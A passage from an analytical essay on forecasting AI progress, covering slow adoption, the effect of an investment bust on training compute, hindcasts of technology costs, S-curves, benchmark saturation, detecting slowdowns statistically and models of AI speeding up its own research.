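Fast-improving models could make the dip last longer. Suppose that a much better model arrives every two years, and the firm keeps ten people permanently on redesign to take advantage of each one. If every redesign adds another 10%, measured output is 90 in years 1 and 2, 99 in years 3 and 4, and 109 in year 5. The firm now spends four years below its starting point instead of two, even though every redesign succeeds. Returns can therefore be poor for several years during rapid progress, and in this example rapid progress is part of the cause.

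### How slowly AI might spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and their diffusion through the economy. They argued that diffusion will take decades even if the methods improve quickly, because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast.

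"AI as Normal Technology" expects the longest delays in adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that learn from such failures will test the next tool for longer before adopting it.

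Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that counts of users exaggerate how far AI has spread. They cited an estimate that Americans used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024, even though many had tried it. The Census series has the same limitation, because a firm where only one employee uses AI may count as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

Most of this argument concerns adoption, so it is consistent with models improving at any speed. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that for some tasks, such as driving, developers have to learn from gradual use in the real world. For those tasks, slow adoption could slow capability growth even if investors remained enthusiastic.

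*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, companies put it into widely used products, and it starts to have measurable effects on society. In its example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The report, for the research organisation RAND, synthesises other people's work. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it.

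The report warned against assuming that AI's economic gains will lag by two to four decades, as electricity's did in American manufacturing. Software companies can deliver a new model over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sufficiently capable AI systems might also help with their own deployment.

Software can be delivered quickly, but this is a weaker reason than it seems to expect a short gap between adopting generative AI and benefiting from it. Factory owners could also get electric motors quickly, but reorganising their factories took decades, and quick delivery does not shorten that kind of work. AI would shorten it if it could do much of the redesign itself. That depends on future capability, so past adoption is not enough to predict how long the gap will be.

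### From lost confidence to slower training

Disappointing returns could slow the growth of AI capability by driving investors away. In the hype-cycle article, the economics commentator Noah Smith predicted an expensive build-out of AI infrastructure, a bust when people realised they did not know how to use AI productively, and then a slow revival. With less investment after such a bust, AI companies would buy fewer chips, so the largest training runs would stop growing and new models would improve less.

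The size of the effect depends on how much of AI's progress comes from more computation. A common approximation multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency with which developers use it. If these grow by factors of c and e a year, their product grows at the logarithmic rate

G = ln(c) + ln(e)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training computation for leading models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Baily and colleagues cited a halving of training costs every eight months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The table rounds these rates to 5 and 3, and also includes a faster efficiency gain of 6 times a year.

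| Scenario | Growth in computation | Growth in efficiency | G | Reduction in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5 times | 3 times | 2.71 | |
| Computation frozen | None | 3 times | 1.10 | 59% |
| Budget frozen, chips still improving | 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.36 | 50% |
| Computation frozen, efficiency also slows | None | 2 times | 0.69 | 74% |
| Faster-efficiency trend | 5 times | 6 times | 3.40 | |
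| Computation frozen on that trend | None | 6 times | 1.79 | 47% |

A freeze in training computation would therefore cut logarithmic growth by about half to three-fifths. This would clearly break the trend, but progress would continue because the same amount of computation would still achieve three to six times as much each year as the year before. If capability scores rise in proportion to G, the ECI's growth would fall from 14 points a year to between 6 and 7, close to its rate before reasoning models.

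These two figures assume that efficiency gains do not depend on computation, which is probably too optimistic. Researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, and often need a large run to check whether an idea that worked on a small model also works on a big one. If a freeze also reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 2 times, the reduction in G would be 74%. But a chip shortage might lead more researchers to work on efficiency. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

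Investors would also have to withdraw for a long time. The third row of the table describes a company that stops increasing its budget but keeps buying better chips, with performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found. Companies could also shift existing chips from serving customers to training. A fall in share prices lasting a few months might have no visible effect on the models.

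### Exposure to a loss of confidence

The four largest buyers of AI infrastructure are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending.

The leading AI developers' revenue is growing quickly but is much smaller than what the four big companies planned to spend. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, these figures are less than a fifth of the planned spending. The comparison is rough because the four companies also use their data centres for their own products and rent them to other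 customers.

An October forecast from Gartner (2026) indicates the scale of revenue that investors are counting on. Gartner estimated that owners of AI data centres would need a cumulative $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030, or $1.7 trillion a year over five years, to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It thought that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if AI providers continue to spend at the current pace.

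A loss of confidence would affect the developers first. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* cited an estimate that OpenAI would spend at least as much cash as it took in until 2029, and so would depend on outside funding until then. The four big companies can pay for much more of their spending with profits from advertising, software and online shopping, and could keep building for a while even if their shareholders objected. But a handful of boards therefore control much of the money, rather as ARPA did in the 1960s, and it would matter more if two or three of them changed their minds than if thousands of customers were disappointed.

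If capital spending fell by 83%, as American venture capital did between 2000 and 2003, the four companies' $725 billion would shrink to about $123 billion a year, or $31 billion a quarter. CFG's figures imply that the same companies spent about $36 billion a quarter on AI in 2023, so the crash would undo three years of growth in spending. The companies would still have the chips they had already installed, but training computation would probably stop growing for several years, roughly as in the table's frozen case.

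There was no sign of such a withdrawal by November 2026. In February, Gartner (2026) had described growth in AI infrastructure as rapid despite concerns about a bubble. In November, it forecast that infrastructure spending would rise by 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion, and that spending on AI servers would rise from $528 billion to $957 billion. Customers' disappointment had lasted more than a year by then without reducing the money available for computing. However, these forecasts are weak evidence against a future crash because they largely reflect orders and plans that companies made while still confident.

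## Forecasting from performance records and detecting a slowdown

The main alternative to the hype cycle is to measure how fast a technology has been improving and assume it will keep improving at the same rate. This method ignores what people expect of the technology. Researchers can check its forecasts by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened.

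### Hindcasts of technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules for predicting a technology's unit cost. They used 10 to 39 years of data for each of 62 technologies, including computer memory, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They fitted each rule to the early years of a series and used it to forecast the later years.

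The two best-known rules were similarly accurate. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In a recent example from space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship* found that each 1% increase in the total payload ever launched was associated with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling.

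Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Errors grew at a fairly regular pace as the forecasts reached further ahead. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

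A rule that fits the past well can still forecast badly. Nordhaus had proposed a combination of the two laws, but Nagy and colleagues dropped it because it made large, erratic errors on new data, even though it matched the data it was fitted to.

A bust that cuts production should slow progress if progress depends on production, but should do little harm if progress depends on time, as in Moore's law. The data can hardly distinguish the two laws, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and when it does, both laws make the same prediction. Few of the 62 technologies ever had the large fall in yearly production needed to distinguish them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction, so a forecaster gains little by consulting both.

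*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, when governments raised production for reasons unrelated to cost. Growing production and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in cost. This suggests that a bust would slow progress without stopping it.

### How large the errors should be

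Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a method that gives a forecast together with its likely error. They worked with the natural logarithm of cost, but the same equation can describe performance:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of performance, μ is a steady yearly drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. The effect of a shock is permanent. After a bad year, growth resumes at the old rate but from a lower starting point, and the technology never makes up the lost ground except by luck.

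To forecast k years ahead, one takes the latest value and extends it at the average rate of the past m years. The variance of the error is about

s²(k + k²/m)

The first term comes from the k future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly. Estimating the drift as an average over m years gives a variance of s²/m, and a forecast of k years multiplies the error in that estimate by k.

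Suppose s = 0.2, m = 10 and k = 5. The variance is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.30, so the standard error is 0.55. Since this is an error in a logarithm, it corresponds to a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. The graphics processors in the first section improved by 23% a year, and s = 0.2 is close to what Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for a technology with that rate. For these processors, the forecast would be a 3.2-fold improvement in five years, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 5.5.

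Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. They attributed this to the tendency of good years to follow good years, and bad years to follow bad ones. Correcting for it raises the standard error in the example to 0.71, which corresponds to a factor of two. Allowing for the uncertainty in s, which is also an estimate, raises the factor to 2.2. The correction is less secure than the basic formula, because they chose its strength to match the observed errors, and the individual series suggested a weaker correction.

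Even an error range of a factor of two over five years is useful, and it is better than a chart with no error range. But the sample, like a list of general-purpose technologies, was selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole period, which a forecaster partway through could not have known. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost rose. The database is also limited to published series, most of them for chemicals, and a product that failed after three years leaves no long series.

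The data also record cost or price, whereas most claims about AI concern the best available model at any price. The drift in the equation is constant, so the method cannot warn of a trend break. Farmer and Lafond acknowledged that breaks occur in their data. Because the hindcasts include them, the error range allows for breaks of ordinary size, but it does not indicate when one will occur. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though Farmer and Lafond had much less data for forecasts that long.

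### Estimating rates from patents

Most technologies have no long record of performance. According to Singh and colleagues, reliable measurements existed for only about 30 fields, which accounted for less than 15% of American patents. In those fields, technologies improved faster when their patents were more central in the network of patent citations. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates of improvement for 1,757 fields, covering 97% of patents.

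Their estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8% for software that manages networks. This wide range is a good reason not to generalize about "technology". A forecaster would learn much more about the future of two products from their fields than from the fact that both are in Gartner's trough.

The fastest-improving fields are mostly software, where, as Singh and colleagues noted, people have rarely measured performance over long periods. This makes the estimates for those fields hard to check. A single rate for each field also cannot show whether its progress is slowing.

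### Why ceilings are hard to see early

An exponential trend cannot describe a technology that is approaching a limit. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is

g = r(1 − y/K)

where y now stands for performance itself, K is the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. The table follows a technology that starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year.

| Performance as a share of the ceiling | Growth as a share of its initial rate | Years since the start |
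|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.8 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% of its initial rate, so the first tenfold gain gives almost no sign of the slowdown. Three years later growth has halved, and about three years after that it has nearly stopped.

Random shocks make the early signs of a slowdown even harder to see. Take two technologies with r = 0.23 and s = 0.2, one at 10% of its ceiling and the other at 1%. The first can improve at most another tenfold and the second a hundredfold, but their growth rates differ by only 0.02 a year. Even if both rates stayed constant, a forecaster would need about 370 years of data to distinguish them at two standard errors. This is why fitting an S-curve to the early part of a record gives an almost arbitrary ceiling.

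Singh and colleagues doubted that S-curves describe technologies in the long run. They argued that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, and that the flattening is often confined to one company or component. Light bulbs fit this account, since fluorescent lamps overtook incandescent bulbs after their performance had levelled off. American coal plants do not fit it. The difference may depend on what is measured. A plant cannot turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into electricity, whereas unit costs can often halve many times before approaching a minimum.

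Engineers could calculate the efficiency limit of steam plants from physics, without waiting for gains to slow. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI capability, so we do not know whether current models are at 1% or 50% of some ceiling.

### Tests that run out of room

Scores on a test capped at 100% can level off even while the technology keeps improving, as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. Suppose models improve by a steady 15 index points a year, and a = 0.2 for a certain benchmark.

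| Year | Index points above the benchmark's difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 4.7% | |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 45.3 points |
| 2 | 15 | 95.3% | 45.3 points |
| 3 | 30 | 99.8% | 4.5 points |

The gain in the third year is a tenth of the gain in the second, although the models improved by exactly as much.

In theory, converting scores to log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), removes the distortion. The four scores become −3, 0, 3 and 6, which form a straight line. In practice, the conversion works only in the middle of the range. On a test with 100 questions, a log odds of 6, or a score of about 99.8%, means that the model gets about one question wrong in every four attempts at the whole test. One badly worded question would then affect the result more than a year of progress. Anyone who claims a stall because scores are flat should therefore first show that the test still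 had room for higher scores.

### How long it takes to detect a slowdown

Suppose that an index without this problem has been rising by 15 points a year, and that growth suddenly halves to 7.5. Eight models appear each year, one every month and a half. Each one scores somewhat above or below the trend, by an amount whose standard deviation, σ, is the scatter. After the break, an analyst fits a new line to the new models. The standard error of its slope is

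σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the release date of each model in years and t̄ is the average date.

With five models, the sum under the root is 0.156. If the scatter is 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5/0.395, or 3.8 points a year. The slope has fallen by 7.5 points a year, which is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a change seriously. The slowdown therefore takes between seven and eight months to detect. With a scatter of 3 points, it takes eight models, or a year.

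These are the times when the expected change reaches the threshold. Because the new models also have scatter, the measured change has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold by then, and a better chance requires a longer wait.

| Assumed scatter | About an even chance of detection | A chance of about 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 5 models, 7.5 months | 7 models, 10.5 months |
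| 3 points | 8 models, 12 months | 10 models, 15 months |

The scatter is an assumption, but there is some reason to expect the higher value. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record in early September 2026 was 8.8 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 if the errors follow a bell curve. Part of that spread comes from uncertainty about the trend.

Detecting a slowdown takes longer than the table suggests because the calculation treats each model as independent evidence, and successive record scores are not independent. A record can only rise, so one exceptionally strong model makes the series look flat until another beats it, as GPT-4 did for a year. Models from the same company also share data and methods. If the eight models a year provided only as much evidence as four independent ones, detection would take about a quarter longer.

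Small slowdowns take much longer to detect. If growth fell by a fifth, from 15 points a year to 12, an analyst would need about 15 months with the lower scatter and nearly two years with the higher. A doubling to 30 points a year would be detectable within about six to eight months, because it changes the slope by twice as much as a halving does.

Analysts can also find slowdowns that are not there. Random scatter alone produces an apparent slowdown of at least two standard errors about 2.3% of the time. Someone who checks after each of eight releases in a year would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. The true chance is lower because the checks use overlapping data, but picking the starting date after seeing the scores raises it.

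The test also assumes that scatter does not accumulate. If AI progress has lasting shocks, as in Farmer and Lafond's equation, slowdowns are far harder to confirm. If growth in the earlier technology with s = 0.2 halved from 23% to 11.5% a year, the drop would take 12 years to exceed two standard errors, even if the old rate were known exactly. With only ten years of earlier data, the drop would never reach that threshold, because the uncertainty about the old rate is too large by itself.

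Most public claims that language models had stalled came days or weeks after a single release, and one score cannot show that the growth rate has changed. However, the slow period after GPT-4 lasted about 15 months, so an analyst who waited for good evidence might have confirmed the slowdown just as growth was speeding up.

### What could slow AI down

A performance record cannot show a break in advance, so forecasters have to look at what produces the improvement. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They gave shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI speeding up AI research as a possible cause of an acceleration. Almost any outcome would fit this range, but it probably reflects accurately what more than 100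 contributors could agree on.

Physical limits could constrain progress even if investors stayed confident. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It also lists possible shortages of chips for training or experiments, and of high-quality data.

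A chip shortage might not only remove the gains from larger training runs but also slow improvements in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues discussed evidence that better methods have helped large models more than small ones. By one estimate, these methods reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If new methods help mainly in ever larger runs, efficiency gains would shrink once the runs stopped growing. But researchers may have found such methods because their employers were paying for large runs, and they might look for other kinds if computing became scarce.

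### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues also asked when AI's help with AI research would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given capability. It has roughly tripled each year, and they assumed that research effort has too, which gives a return of 1.

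The second is how much each ECI point adds to research effort. The third is how much capability rises with efficiency. They estimated from Epoch's data that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the ECI. So for the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

They had almost no direct evidence on the second number, the productivity gain per point, so they made a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point. The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

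At 0.56, the feedback is strong but shrinks with each round. If researchers find an extra 1% of efficiency, better models eventually add another 0.56%, those gains add another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Above 1, each round would be larger than the one before. To reach 1, the 16 points would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues pointed out. It is the engineers' own estimate, and their work is only part of what research requires. But the result is also sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be 2.1 and the product 1.18, so the acceleration would already be self-sustaining.

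The ECI's own growth can be used to check which estimate is closer. Training computation has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the index should rise by 6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 17 points a year. If efficiency improves tenfold, the index should rise by about 25. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lower estimate fits much better. This supports the conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although the check relies on the same figure of 6.5 and on estimates of computation that are uncertain for recent models.

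Cunningham and colleagues expect the second number to rise. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be temporary, because AI may improve only some parts of the research process. Suppose that training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computation falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further improvements to that step can't help much. An index would show a burst of fast growth followed by a return to the old rate or a slower one, and extrapolating from the burst would greatly overestimate later growth.

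The gains may also be easy ones that soon run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compared an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because observers say that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions up to that point. METR had six AI models start from a highly optimised version, in which the easy improvements should already have been made. One small training task is limited evidence about research at a large company, but it tests original contribution better than asking engineers how much faster they feel.

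Finally, an acceleration could be confined to work that software can check. Cunningham and colleagues thought this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all kinds of work.

### How forecasters have done

Experts can account for things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a coming chip shortage, but whether they forecast better is less clear. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts with extrapolations by Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

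Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond noted that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Herbert Simon's forecast for AI was also far too optimistic. We therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts are consistently too cautious or too bold.

Trend forecasts of AI benchmarks have a mixed record even on a single index. Extending the ECI's trend from June 2024 underestimated the August 2025 figure by more than ten points, because growth sped up during that period. Epoch's line through models released up to June 2026 came within two points of GPT-6 Astra's score that September, but that forecast covered only a few months, and the growth rate did not change during them. People who judged AI by its reception in 2024 or early 2026 did no better than the trend forecasts.

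Forecasts of a future acceleration cannot be checked yet. In August 2025, METR published a small study in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) estimated the chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029. Effective computation combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the methods. The median expert's estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster's was 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These estimates do not strictly conflict, because they answer different questions, but such a system would make the tripling much more likely.
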